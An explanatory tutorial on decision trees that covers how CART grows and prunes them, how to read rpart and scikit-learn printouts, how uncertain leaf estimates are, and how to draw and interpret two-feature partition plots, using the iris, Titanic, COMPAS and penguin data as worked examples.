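# Reading a decision tree: splits, leaves and partition plots as a way to see what a model has learned

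## What a decision tree is and how it is learned from data

A decision tree is a model that predicts an outcome by applying a short sequence of tests to a case, with each result determining the next test. The outcome may be a category, such as a plant's species, or a number, such as a price.

In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center wanted a simple way to identify which new heart attack patients were at risk of dying within 30 days. They followed 215 patients after a heart attack and recorded 19 variables for each, including age and blood pressure. According to *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, an introductory column from the American Mathematical Society, the tree learned from these records was more accurate than any other known test and needed only three questions: the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours,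 the patient's age, and whether the patient had sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat).

### The parts of a tree

A feature is a recorded property of a case that the model may use. A class is one of the categories the model has to tell apart. The standard teaching example is a set of 150 iris flowers that the British statistician Ronald Fisher made famous in 1936. The three classes are the species setosa, versicolor and virginica, with 50 flowers each. The four features are the length and width of the petals and of the sepals, the leaf-like parts outside the petals.

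Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, prints a tree for these flowers with two tests. The first checks whether the petal is shorter than 2.45 cm. This is true of all 50 setosa flowers and no others, and the tree predicts setosa for any such flower. The remaining 100 flowers go on to the second test, which checks whether the petal is narrower than 1.75 cm. The tree predicts versicolor for the 54 that are narrower, which is right for 49 and wrong for five virginica. It predicts virginica for the other 46, which is right for 45 and wrong for one versicolor. In total, the tree misclassifies six of the 150 flowers, or 4%.

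Each point in the tree that cases reach is a node, and all cases start at the top node, called the root. A split is a test at a node, usually of whether one feature is below a threshold. A node with no test is a leaf, and every case that reaches it gets the same prediction. The path to a leaf consists of the conditions a case meets on the way from the root. A case reaches the virginica leaf if its petal length is at least 2.45 cm and its petal width is at least 1.75 cm. The depth of a tree is the number of splits on its longest path, which is two here.

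Each flower fits exactly one path. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes a test for whether a model is explainable by its own structure. When it applies the test to trees, it relies on this property to treat an explanation of every path as an explanation of the whole model.

### What "glass-box" means

The iris tree is a glass-box model, which means a person can read its complete prediction rule directly, without a second model to explain it. Anyone with the printed tree and a ruler can measure any flower and get the same prediction as the software. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) also counts linear regression as a glass-box model and calls the explanations such models provide lossless.

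The opposite of a small tree is a black box. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the term both for models too complex for a person to follow and for models whose owners keep the formula secret. To explain a black box, analysts have to approximate it after training. Two popular tools for this, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Analysts don't need these tools for a small tree, as Rudin and colleagues point out, because they can already see which features it uses and how.

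*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested how far estimates of feature importance can be from the true ranking. The study used a glass-box model whose true ranking was known exactly, and ran the explanation tools on it as if it were a black box. Agreement between the rankings was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. A version of SHAP that works with any model reached 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples.

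The glass-box claim is about the rule only, and a complete rule may still be long or unhelpful. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) places the threshold between glass-box and black-box systems on a spectrum of complexity. Sokol notes in his course slides, *Decision Trees*, that large trees may become incomprehensible while remaining transparent. Every step can be read, but there are too many of them. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives an example. If the real boundary between two classes is the diagonal line y = x, a tree has to approximate it with a staircase of small splits, and the resulting long list of if-then rules hides that simple relation.

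Readability does not guarantee trust either. Rudin and colleagues say that an interpretable model lets its users decide whether to trust it, and those users may well decide not to.

### Where the method came from

Morgan and Sonquist published the first regression-tree algorithm, AID, in 1963, and Messenger and Mandell extended the approach to predicting classes in 1972. By Loh's account, neither attracted much interest at first. Einhorn showed by simulation in 1972 that AID could severely overfit, fitting accidents of the sample that would not recur in new data. The turning point was *Classification and Regression Trees*, a 1984 book by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. Their procedure, CART, kept AID's search method and added a systematic way to cut back an overgrown tree.

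Computer scientists developed much the same method while studying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Interviews with specialists typically produced a few rules per working day, and a complex system might need thousands. In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) presented learning from examples as a way around this bottleneck. He had first developed his program, ID3, in response to a problem from Donald Michie about whether certain chess endgame positions were lost for one side. ID3 was based on a framework that Hunt and colleagues had published in 1966. Its 1993 successor, C4.5, could also handle numerical features.

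CART is still in everyday use. Therneau and Atkinson (2026), in *Recursive Partitioning and Regression Trees*, say that the March 2026 version of their package for the statistical language R implements most of the 1984 book. The Python library scikit-learn also uses an optimised version of CART.

### Growing the tree

Training starts with all the cases at the root. The program tries every available split, keeps the best one and divides the cases accordingly. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups. This procedure is usually called greedy because it chooses whatever split looks best at the current step and never revises an earlier one.

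Thresholds that divide the cases the same way count as one split. No iris in the set has a petal between 1.9 and 3.0 cm long, so any threshold in that gap gives the same split, and 2.45 cm is just the midpoint. A feature with n distinct values therefore offers n − 1 splits. Many irises share the same measurements to the millimetre, so the four features have only 35, 23, 43 and 22 distinct values, which gives 119 possible splits at the root.

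To rank the candidates the program needs a measure of how mixed a group is. CART's usual choice is the Gini impurity, the chance that two cases drawn with replacement from a node belong to different classes. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_K are the shares of the K classes in the node, then

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

Each squared share is the chance that both draws come from that class. The squared shares add up to the chance that the two draws match, and the impurity G is one minus that sum. A node with only one class has an impurity of 0. Impurity is highest when all classes are equally common, and for three classes that maximum is two thirds.

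The score of a split is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their size. In the notation of scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, slightly simplified, this is

(n_left / n) × G_left + (n_right / n) × G_right

where n is the number of cases in the node before the split. The program keeps the feature and threshold with the lowest score, in other words the split that lowers impurity most. For the irises the nodes look like this:

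| Node | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root, all 150 flowers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.667 |
| Petal length below 2.45 cm (leaf) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Petal length 2.45 cm or more | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.500 |
| Of these, petal width below 1.75 cm (leaf) | 0 | 49 | 5 | 0.168 |
| Of these, petal width 1.75 cm or more (leaf) | 0 | 1 | 45 | 0.043 |

The impurity at the root is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.667. The first split puts a third of the flowers in a pure node and two thirds in a node with impurity 0.5, so the average falls to 0.333. The second split leaves the setosa leaf unchanged and divides the other 100 flowers into groups of 54 and 46. The group of 54 has impurity 1 − (49/54)² − (5/54)² = 0.168, and the group of 46 has impurity 1 − (1/46)² − (45/46)² = 0.043. The average over all 150 flowers is now (50 × 0 + 54 × 0.168 + 46 × 0.043) / 150 = 0.074.

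A split at a petal width of 0.8 cm separates the setosa flowers just as cleanly as the first of these splits and lowers the impurity by the same amount. One of the iris trees in the scikit-learn guide begins with a split on petal width.

Choosing the split that leaves the fewest errors can miss useful splits, as Therneau and Atkinson (2019) explain in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*. Suppose 80% of the cases in a node belong to class 1, and a split produces one group with 54% of class 1 and another with 100%. Class 1 is the majority in both groups, so the predictions and the number of errors stay the same. The split is still useful because it isolates a group about which there is no doubt, so only the other group needs more work. Gini impurity reflects this improvement, falling from 0.32 to about 0.22.

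ID3 used a different measure, entropy, which is the expected amount of information, in bits, needed to state a case's class. Quinlan's worked example has 14 Saturday mornings, nine suitable for an unnamed activity and five unsuitable, with an entropy of 0.940 bits. Knowing the outlook (sunny, overcast or rain) reduces entropy by an average of 0.246 bits, humidity by 0.151, wind by 0.048 and temperature by 0.029, so ID3 puts outlook at the root. The choice of measure seldom matters much. According to Therneau and Atkinson, Gini impurity and entropy nearly always lead to the same split when there are two classes.

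For numerical outcomes the counterpart of Gini impurity is variance. A leaf predicts the mean ȳ of its n training cases, and its impurity is their average squared distance from that mean:

V = (1/n) × [(y₁ − ȳ)² + (y₂ − ȳ)² + … + (yₙ − ȳ)²]

Four cases with outcomes 2, 4, 10 and 12 have a mean of 7 and a variance of 17. Splitting them between the second and third gives groups with means of 3 and 11, each with a variance of 1. The search is otherwise the same. Molnar, in *Decision trees*, grows a tree of this kind for a bicycle rental service whose popularity was rising. The tree predicts about 1,800 rentals a day for roughly the first 105 days and 3,900 from then until day 430. After that, it predicts 4,600 rentals on days below 12 degrees and 6,600 on warmer days.

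### Stopping and pruning

Without a limit, the search continues until every leaf is pure or no split would make the leaves purer. On the iris data, it adds splits to fit the six flowers that the two-test tree gets wrong. But versicolor and virginica overlap in petal size, so splits inside the overlap reflect individual flowers more than differences between the species. Einhorn found this kind of overfitting in AID.

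A program can stop splitting early, for instance at a maximum depth or when a leaf would hold too few cases. It can also reject any split that lowers impurity by less than some minimum, but this rule is risky because a split that lowers impurity only slightly may make a much better split possible further down. As an extreme example, suppose a case belongs to a class when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is "yes", and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either feature alone does not lower impurity at all, but splitting on one and then the other separates the classes perfectly.

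Breiman and his co-authors therefore let the tree grow too large and then prune it, which means removing splits from the bottom upwards and turning the nodes above them into leaves. To decide how far to go, they put a price on leaves:

R_α(T) = R(T) + α × (number of leaves in T)

R(T) is the share of training cases that the tree T misclassifies, and α is the penalty added for each leaf. When α is 0, the full tree has the lowest penalized error. As α rises, smaller and smaller trees replace it, each pruned from the one before.

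Sokol shows an iris tree with a third split, which takes the 54 flowers in the versicolor leaf and relabels those with petals longer than 4.95 cm as virginica. This changes the prediction for six flowers, four correctly and two wrongly, so the tree makes two fewer errors but has one more leaf. Two errors in 150 is 0.013, so pruning removes the third split if α is above that. Removing the petal-width split as well would raise the errors from six to 50, which is worthwhile only if α exceeds 44/150, or 0.293. Between those two values of α, the tree with two splits has the lowest sum of error rate and leaf penalty of the three.

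CART chooses the penalty on tree size by cross-validation, because a larger tree never does worse on the training data. It divides the cases into about ten parts, grows and prunes trees on all but one, counts the errors on the remaining part, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Several penalties often do about equally well, and which of them has the lowest estimated error can be close to random. Therneau and Atkinson's rule of thumb is therefore to treat every tree within one standard error of the lowest estimated error as tied and choose the simplest.

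### What the procedure optimises

At each node, the algorithm chooses the split that makes the next two groups of training cases as pure as possible. Pruning then penalises larger trees and checks performance on cases held back from training. Neither step tests whether a feature causes the outcome. Short petals help identify a setosa iris, for example, but they are if anything an effect of the plant's genes, not the cause of its species. A feature missing from the tree may also still be relevant. Loh recounts a 1973 warning from Doyle that when two features are highly correlated, at most one of them may appear in the tree, which can mislead readers about their relative importance. In the iris tree, for example, petal width would have worked exactly as well as petal length at the root. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman partly conflated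 two aims, making models readable and discovering causes. Rudin considers readability useful in its own right and would leave causes to methods designed for causal inference.

A greedy search chooses each split before considering the ones that follow, so it does not optimize the tree as a whole. Quinlan acknowledged in 1986 that ID3 could overlook better trees. Searching over whole trees is possible but takes a lot of computation. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), it is typically feasible only to depth 4 on most datasets. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) found the same limit when it gave one such search ten minutes per tree.

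## Reading the tree diagram from the root to the leaves

A person reads a finished tree from the root down to the leaves, whatever search produced it. The iris tree with two tests is small enough to show every step.

### The procedure

Before looking at any split, a reader needs to know what each feature measures, in what unit, and what each class stands for. The thresholds in the iris tree are in centimetres. A typical setosa petal is 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide. If someone enters these measurements in millimetres, as 14 and 2, the tree classifies the flower as virginica, because 14 is above 2.45 and 2 is above 1.75, and the software gives no warning. If the analyst supplies no feature names, scikit-learn labels the features x[0], x[1] and so on, counting from zero, so x[3] is the fourth column, petal width. Scikit-learn matches class names to classes in the numerical order of their codes,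 so a list typed in another order puts the wrong species on the leaves.

The reader next needs to know which branch means "yes". The iris tree is usually drawn with "yes" on the left, so flowers with petals shorter than 2.45 cm go left at the root, and flowers with petals narrower than 1.75 cm go left at the second test. Other drawings follow other conventions, so it helps to follow one case to its leaf and compare the result with the software's prediction. scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure* uses a flower whose petal is 5.1 cm long and 2.4 cm wide. In the two-test tree, which doesn't use the sepal measurements, the flower goes right at the root because 5.1 is not below 2.45. At the second test, 2.4 is not below 1.75, so it goes right again and reaches the virginica leaf.

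Once the directions are clear, the reader can write out every leaf as an if-then rule:

- If the petal is shorter than 2.45 cm, predict setosa.
- If the petal is at least 2.45 cm long and narrower than 1.75 cm, predict versicolor.
- If the petal is at least 2.45 cm long and at least 1.75 cm wide, predict virginica.

Deeper trees often test one feature twice on the same path. Sokol's larger iris tree splits the versicolor leaf again at a petal length of 4.95 cm, so one path has two conditions on length and one on width. The length conditions combine into an interval, and the rule becomes "if the petal is 2.45 to 4.95 cm long and narrower than 1.75 cm, predict versicolor". Software can merge such conditions. In *Plotting rpart trees with the rpart.plot package*, Milborrow (2021) shows a tree for the timber volume of cherry trees in which one path requires a girth below 16 and then below 12.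 The printed rule keeps only the second condition. A path may also contain conditions that are redundant for other reasons, and merging does not remove those.

The last step is to read the number of training cases in each leaf, the share of each class and the prediction, which is the leaf's most common class. The versicolor leaf holds 54 flowers, of which 49 (90.7%) are versicolor and five (9.3%) are virginica. The predicted class alone does not show that this prediction is less certain than that of the setosa leaf, where all 50 flowers are setosa.

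### What the printouts show

The R package rpart prints a tree as indented text with one line per node. Williams explains the columns in *Interpret RPart Decision Tree*. Each line gives the node's number and condition, followed by n, the number of training cases in the node; loss, the number of those cases whose class differs from the node's label; yval, the label; and yprob, the class shares. For example, the versicolor leaf is node 6, with n = 54, loss = 5, yval = versicolor and shares of 0, 0.907 and 0.093. An asterisk marks each leaf. Each line includes its own condition, so readers can't confuse the left and right branches. Inner nodes also have labels, but these are never used as predictions. The root of the iris tree is labelled setosa, although all three species are tied there.

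The companion package rpart.plot draws the tree with "yes" on the left. The left branch can hold either the smaller or the larger values, since the test may use < or ≥. In Milborrow's tree for passengers of the Titanic, males reach the test "age ≥ 9.5", and the older ones go left to a leaf labeled "died", 0.17 and 61%. The 0.17 is the share of passengers in the leaf who survived, because with two classes the default is to print the share of the second class, whichever class the leaf predicts. The 61% is the share of all passengers who reach the leaf. Other settings can change what the first number means. The leaf for women shows 0.73 by default, because 339 of the 466 women survived, but 0.26 under a setting that divides by all 1,309 passengers.

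In scikit-learn's diagrams, cases at or below the threshold go to the left. The labels "True" and "False" appear only beside the two branches at the root, so the reader has to remember the convention lower in the tree. The difference between rpart's < and scikit-learn's ≤ matters only for a case exactly on the threshold, and no iris can fall exactly on a petal-width threshold of 1.75 cm when petals are measured to the nearest millimetre.

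The "value" entry is easier to misread. In a scikit-learn diagram of the iris tree, the versicolor leaf has value = [0, 49, 5], the counts of the three species. The stored array, which programmers often print directly, now holds shares, so the same leaf appears there as [0, 0.907, 0.093]. Andy (2016), in *Issue with DecisionTreeClassifier*, a message on the project's mailing list, described that array as the weighted number of samples in each class, and code from that time may be written for counts. Weights can also make the diagram misleading. Suppose an analyst gives each virginica flower twice the weight of the others, and a leaf holds the same 54 flowers. Going by scikit-learn's plotting code, the box then has samples = 54 but value = [0, 49, 10], which looks like 17% virginica, although only 5 of the 54 flowers are virginica.

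The colour of a node in these diagrams depends on how far its most common class leads the next. The node is white if the two are tied and fully coloured if it is pure, meaning all its cases belong to one class. Even a node with a single case gets the full colour, so a dark leaf may be based on very little data.

Parr and Grover, in *How to visualize decision trees*, found such diagrams difficult for beginners and wrote their own package, dtreeviz. At each inner node of a classification tree, it draws a histogram of the feature being tested, coloured by class, with a wedge at the threshold. Readers can see whether the threshold lies in an empty gap, as the first one does for the irises, or in the middle of an overlap between classes, as the second one does. The package can also trace a single case, marking where it falls at each test with an orange wedge.

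| Output | Left branch | A classification leaf shows | A regression leaf shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| rpart text | No left or right; each line has its own condition | Number of cases, number wrong, predicted class, class shares | Number of cases, deviance, mean |
| rpart.plot default | "Yes", for a test with < or ≥ | Predicted class, one or more class shares, percentage of all cases | Mean, percentage of all cases |
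| scikit-learn diagram | "True", for a test with ≤ | Impurity, number of cases, weighted class counts | Squared error, number of cases, mean |
| dtreeviz | Below the threshold | Pie chart of classes, sized by number of cases | A dot for each outcome, with a line at the mean |

Rounding can also hide the exact threshold a model uses. For features that take only whole numbers, rpart usually puts thresholds halfway between consecutive numbers, and rpart.plot rounds them for display. A Titanic split at 2.5 siblings or spouses aboard therefore appears as "≥ 3", although both thresholds divide the passengers in the same way.

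### How far to trust a leaf

The 9.3% of virginica in the versicolor leaf comes from five flowers out of 54, so it is a rough estimate of the share among all flowers that would reach the leaf. The Wilson interval, a standard method for shares based on small counts, shows how rough. For a share p among n cases, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 5/54 and n = 54, the interval runs from 4.0% to 19.9%. The true error rate of the leaf could plausibly be half of what the printout shows, or twice as much. For the virginica leaf, with one error in 46, the interval is 0.4% to 11.3%.

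The error rate of a pure leaf is also uncertain. The setosa leaf has no errors among 50 flowers, and the interval for its error rate runs from 0 to 7.1%. For a pure leaf with a single training case, the interval runs from 0 to 79%, yet the diagram shows a share of 1 for both leaves.

Even these intervals are too optimistic, because they treat the leaf's flowers as a random sample. The program tried every alternative threshold on the same 100 flowers and chose 1.75 cm because it sorted them best. Part of that good sorting is due to chance and will not carry over to new flowers. The effect grows as the program tries more splits and allows smaller leaves, and a tree grown until every leaf is pure shows a share of 100% in every leaf.

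The printout in Williams's *Using Iris* shows roughly how large the effect is for the irises. It gives errors as a fraction of the 100 that a tree with no splits would make. The three-leaf tree scores 0.06 on the training data and 0.11 in cross-validation, or 6 and 11 errors among the 150 flowers (4% and 7.3%). The standard error of the cross-validated figure is about three flowers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Cross-validation also grows a new tree each time, so its result measures the growing procedure rather than any particular leaf of the final tree.

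To check a particular leaf, an analyst needs held-out cases, meaning cases not used to grow or prune the tree. The analyst runs them through the finished tree and counts how many it gets right in each leaf. In scikit-learn, the `apply` method returns the leaf that each case reaches.

Small datasets leave few held-out cases to count in each leaf. The scikit-learn example trains on 112 irises and holds out 38, or about 13 for each of three leaves. One error in 13 is 7.7%, with a Wilson interval from 1% to 33%. This estimate is less favorable than the training share and much less precise. An analyst with so little data cannot say much about a single leaf, and the diagram does not make that obvious.

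### Leaves that predict a number

A regression leaf predicts the mean of its training outcomes, which may not be close to any of them. If the four outcomes 2, 4, 10 and 12 from the earlier example share a leaf, the prediction is 7, which is at least 3 away from each of them.

Printouts differ in how much of this they show. A scikit-learn box for this leaf shows squared_error = 17.0 and value = 7.0. The square root of 17, about 4.1, is the standard deviation, which is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the outcome. For an ordinary regression tree, rpart's text output gives the deviance, which is the sum of the squared distances from the mean. Here it is 68, and dividing it by the number of cases gives the same 17. The default drawing in rpart.plot shows only the mean and the percentage of cases. In Milborrow's cherry-tree example, trees with a girth of 12 to 16 get a predicted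 volume of 31, but the drawing doesn't show how much their volumes vary.

The dots in dtreeviz show that the four outcomes form two clusters with nothing in between, which a standard deviation does not show. Parr and Grover first tried box plots for these leaves but dropped them because they showed the distribution less well.

Readers also need to distinguish the precision of a leaf's mean from the spread of its cases. With 100 cases in a leaf and a standard deviation of 4.1, the 95% interval for the mean extends only about 0.8 either side, but individual outcomes would still often lie 4 or more from the mean. More data makes the mean more precise but doesn't reduce the spread within the leaf, which would require a useful further split.

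### When one leaf is much worse than the rest

Overall accuracy is the average of the leaves' accuracies, weighted by how many cases reach each leaf, so a small leaf has little effect on it. If 95% of cases reach leaves that are right 95% of the time, and the other 5% reach a leaf that is right half the time, overall accuracy is still 92.8%. The diagram shows that last leaf's rule in the same form as the others, even though it is no better than a coin toss for the people it applies to.

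Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2023), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, propose judging a tree by its worst leaf. They define the leaf accuracy of a tree T as

A(T) = the minimum, over all leaves, of (correctly classified cases in the leaf) / (cases in the leaf)

The iris tree classifies 96% of its training samples correctly overall. Its three leaves classify 50 of 50, 49 of 54 and 45 of 46 samples correctly, so the lowest accuracy in any leaf is 90.7%.

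One of their examples uses the COMPAS data, which record whether criminal defendants re-offended within two years. A leaf of their tree predicts that a defendant under 23 with up to three prior counts will re-offend. The prediction is correct for 66.8% of the training cases in the leaf but only 60% of the test cases, so anyone who treats the leaf as a rule about such defendants would be wrong in 40% of the test cases.

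Their method looks for the tree whose least accurate leaf is as accurate as possible. It uses mixed-integer optimisation, in which a solver searches for the best values of many variables, some restricted to whole numbers, subject to constraints. The variables encode which feature and threshold each node uses and which leaf each case reaches. Another variable, Q, must not exceed the accuracy of any leaf that contains cases, and the solver tries to make Q as large as possible. The trees have a depth of at most 4 and at least 50 training cases per leaf. The search starts from a CART tree and runs for up to eight hours on eight processor cores. Afterwards the program merges neighbouring leaves that predict the same class.

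Nemecek and colleagues compared the method with CART trees under the same limits, on 23 two-class datasets with ten random divisions into training and test data. The method's accuracy in the worst leaf on test data was 7.09 percentage points higher on average. The largest gain was on the heloc dataset, from 48.8% to 67.2%. Accuracy in the worst leaf also rose from 45.0% to 57.1% on COMPAS, but it fell slightly on three datasets.

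The average accuracy of CART's worst leaf was below 50% on ten of the 23 datasets, compared with two for the new method. With two classes, a leaf that is right less than half the time would do better by predicting the opposite. These low accuracies are partly due to chance, since a tree of depth 4 can have 16 leaves, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be low even when the leaves are equally good. Chance does not explain the improvement over CART, because both methods were tested in the same way.

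The paper's most striking illustration shows a larger gain than is typical. It compares two trees for the pol dataset with similar overall accuracy, but the accuracy in the worst leaf is 57.1% for CART and 86.5% for the new method. Averaged over all ten divisions of the dataset, the worst-leaf accuracies were 60.7% and 65.5%. The solver also stopped well short of proving its trees optimal, so trees with a more accurate worst leaf may exist in many cases.

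The improvement lowers overall accuracy. On COMPAS, the new tree's accuracy was below 65%, compared with just under 67% for a CART tree of the same depth and above 68% for XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many trees. Nemecek and colleagues recover most of the loss by training a separate XGBoost model inside each leaf. But the combined model's predictions matched the shallow tree's in only 62.3% of cases on average, and in the other cases the tree's rule does not explain the prediction. A later version of the paper, *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2026), replaces "validity" in the title with "usefulness". That seems the better word, because a leaf with 57% accuracy still shows correctly what the model does, even though it is a poor guide to what will happen.

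### Common misreadings

A tree's thresholds depend on the sample, though their exact numbers make them look like facts about the world. In the iris tree, each threshold is the midpoint between two sampled measurements, so the petal-width threshold of 1.75 cm separates petals 1.7 cm wide from petals 1.8 cm wide. Other splits would have done almost as well. Williams's iris printout lists the runners-up for each split, scored by the fall in impurity multiplied by the number of cases. At the second test, petal width at 1.75 cm scores 39.0 and petal length at 4.75 cm scores 37.4. The scikit-learn example, trained on 112 flowers, uses petal length for its second test, with a threshold of 4.95 cm. A doctor or loan officer who treats a tree's threshold as a natural cut-off is relying on a choice that a slightly different sample could have changed.

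The share in a leaf is an average over all the flowers in it, and the probability for a particular flower can be very different. In the versicolor leaf, 9.3% of the flowers are virginica. Sokol's third split, which comes after this tree stops, separates off the six flowers with the longest petals. Four of those six are virginica, compared with only one of the other 48. It is hard to decide whether to split further, because six flowers are too few for a reliable share.

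Each class's share of a leaf also depends on how common the class was in the training data. Fisher's set has 50 flowers of each species. If virginica were a tenth as common as versicolor in a meadow, and the petals otherwise looked the same, the leaf would be expected to hold 0.5 virginica for every 49 versicolor, or about 1% virginica. The same caution applies to any tree trained on artificially balanced classes.

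People reading a path from root to leaf readily infer causes that the tree doesn't show. In Milborrow's Titanic tree, boys under 9.5 years with fewer than three siblings aboard had a survival rate of 0.89, while those with three or more had a rate of 0.05. Milborrow suggests that boys with more siblings stayed with their families and did not board a lifeboat. That may be right, but the split is no evidence for it over other explanations. Large families may have travelled more often in the cheaper classes, and Milborrow notes that passengers in higher classes were more likely to survive. The counts are also small. Each leaf holds about 2% of the passengers, and the printed shares imply that 24 of 27 boys survived in one leaf and 1 of 20 in the other. The difference in survival is too large to be explained by the small samples alone, but the tree would have made the same split whether siblings,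 ticket class or something else caused it.

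## Drawing and reading a partition plot of two features

The iris tree with two tests uses only petal length and petal width, so the whole model can be drawn in two dimensions. With length on the horizontal axis and width on the vertical axis, every possible petal is a point on the plane. A partition plot divides this plane into rectangles, one for each leaf, and colours each rectangle by its leaf's prediction. The training flowers can be added as points to show where they lie relative to the thresholds.

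### How the splits become rectangles

The drawing starts with the whole plane as one rectangle. The root split cuts it with a vertical line at a length of 2.45 cm, and the part to the left is the setosa leaf. The second split applies only to flowers in the root's right branch, so its horizontal line, at a width of 1.75 cm, starts at the vertical line and runs right. Each split cuts one rectangle in two, so a tree with k splits produces k + 1 rectangles.

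A program can get the same result by working out one leaf at a time. McDermott, in *parttree*, an R package for partition plots, does this in essentially the following way:

1. Set the lower bound of both features to −∞ and the upper bound of both to ∞.
2. Follow the path from the root to the leaf, one condition at a time.
3. If the condition is "feature < t", lower that feature's upper bound to t, unless it is already smaller.
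4. If the condition is "feature ≥ t", raise that feature's lower bound to t, unless it is already larger.
5. At the leaf, draw the rectangle with these four bounds in the colour of the leaf's prediction.

For the iris tree, parttree gives these bounds in centimetres:

| Leaf | Length from | Length to | Width from | Width to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | −∞ | 2.45 | −∞ | ∞ |
| Versicolor | 2.45 | ∞ | −∞ | 1.75 |
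| Virginica | 2.45 | ∞ | 1.75 | ∞ |

The third and fourth steps also merge repeated tests of one feature. One parttree test case is a seven-leaf tree that splits irises on petal length and sepal width. One path requires a petal length of at least 4.25 cm, then below 6.05, then below 5.15, and then a sepal width below 3.05. The 6.05 bound is redundant because 5.15 is stricter, so the four conditions set only three edges of the rectangle.

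The rectangles cover the plane without gaps or overlaps. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) contrast this with models made of separate if-then rules. Several such rules may apply to one case, and the model then needs a voting scheme to settle conflicts.

Some arrangements of rectangles cannot come from a tree, as a figure in the textbook chapter *Additive Models, Trees, and Related Methods* illustrates. A simple example is a pinwheel, with four long rectangles around a small central square. The root split must run straight across the whole plot, but any such line would cut through at least one of the five pieces. A tree can still reproduce the pinwheel's predictions with more than five leaves.

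### Matching rectangles, data and boundaries

A reader can start with one rectangle and turn its edges back into conditions. The versicolor rectangle has a left edge at a petal length of 2.45 cm and a top edge at a petal width of 1.75 cm. Its other two sides are the frame of the plot, because the rule has no upper limit on length and no lower limit on width. A reader can also check the plot against the tree diagram by finding a known flower. The flower with a petal 5.1 cm long and 2.4 cm wide lies at the upper right, in the virginica rectangle, and the tree diagram also classifies it as virginica.

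The units on the axes need the same care as in a diagram. Guidotti and colleagues follow a patient with a lung capacity of −1.568 through a tree for a synthetic Covid-19 dataset. The value is standardised, meaning that the patient's lung capacity is 1.568 standard deviations below the mean. This is below the tree's threshold of −1.02, but a doctor can't use that threshold until someone converts it back to litres. If the mean were 3.8 litres and the standard deviation 0.9, the threshold would be about 2.9 litres.

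The next step is to add the training data, with each point coloured by its true class. In the introduction to parttree, McDermott predicts the species of 342 penguins from flipper length and bill length. The tree predicts Gentoo for flippers of at least 206.5 mm. For shorter flippers, it predicts Adelie if the bill is shorter than 43.35 mm and Chinstrap otherwise. Ten of the 17 penguins it misclassifies are Chinstraps, with five in the Gentoo rectangle and five in the Adelie rectangle.

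The text printout contains the same counts, but the plot also shows how far each misclassified case lies from an edge. In the iris plot, the one misclassified versicolor petal is 1.8 cm wide, just above the line at 1.75 cm, so a small measurement error could explain the mistake. Such an error is unlikely to explain the misclassification of one virginica petal, which is 5.6 cm long and only 1.4 cm wide.

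Points can also overlap. Several setosa petals measure 1.4 by 0.2 cm and appear as a single dot. parttree's *Plot decision tree partitions* describes a jitter option, which moves each point by a small random amount. Jitter can mislead near a threshold, since moving the point for a 1.7 cm petal up by more than 0.05 cm would put it on the wrong side of the line.

**Leaf edges and decision boundaries.** Some lines in a partition plot separate two leaves with the same prediction. Sokol's larger iris tree predicts virginica in the part of the versicolor rectangle to the right of 4.95 cm, and also in the rectangle above it. The line between them is a leaf edge but not a decision boundary, because crossing it does not change the predicted species. The two virginica rectangles form one L-shaped region.

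This region is easier to see without borders, and McDermott recommends removing them to show the overall fit. The borders still matter to someone who uses the class shares. In Sokol's tree, virginica makes up four of the six flowers (67%) below the line but 45 of the 46 (98%) above it.

**Interactions.** Two features interact in a model when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. A reader can look for this by comparing the colour changes across the plot at two different heights. In the two-test iris tree, the prediction for a petal 1 cm wide changes from setosa to versicolor as its length passes 2.45 cm, while the prediction for a petal 2 cm wide changes from setosa to virginica. A line that stops partway across the plot often signals an interaction, but there can also be one when the lines run all the way across. This happens in the earlier example of two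 yes-or-no features where exactly one has to be "yes", whose four rectangles alternate in colour like a chessboard.

An interaction in the plot is a feature of the model, and the data may support it only weakly. The width line in the iris plot stops at 2.45 cm because the setosa leaf was already pure, so the program did not split it again. In other trees, a line can stop because too few cases remained on the far side for the program to find a difference there.

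### Regions without data

The upper left corner of the iris plot represents petals that are short but very wide. A petal 1.5 cm long and 2 cm wide would fall there, and the tree would predict setosa because the length is below 2.45 cm. No setosa flower in the data has a petal wider than 0.6 cm, and every petal wider than that is at least 3 cm long, so nothing in the training data supports this prediction. Another tree that fits the training data just as well can predict a different species in that corner.

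The colour covers far more of the plot than the flowers do. If the axes run from the smallest to the largest measurement, 1.0 to 6.9 cm for length and 0.1 to 2.5 cm for width, the visible part of the setosa rectangle has an area of 1.45 × 2.4 = 3.48 cm². All 50 setosa flowers lie in a box that runs from 1.0 to 1.9 cm in length and 0.1 to 0.6 cm in width, with an area of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 cm². About 87% of the visible setosa rectangle therefore contains no flowers of any species.

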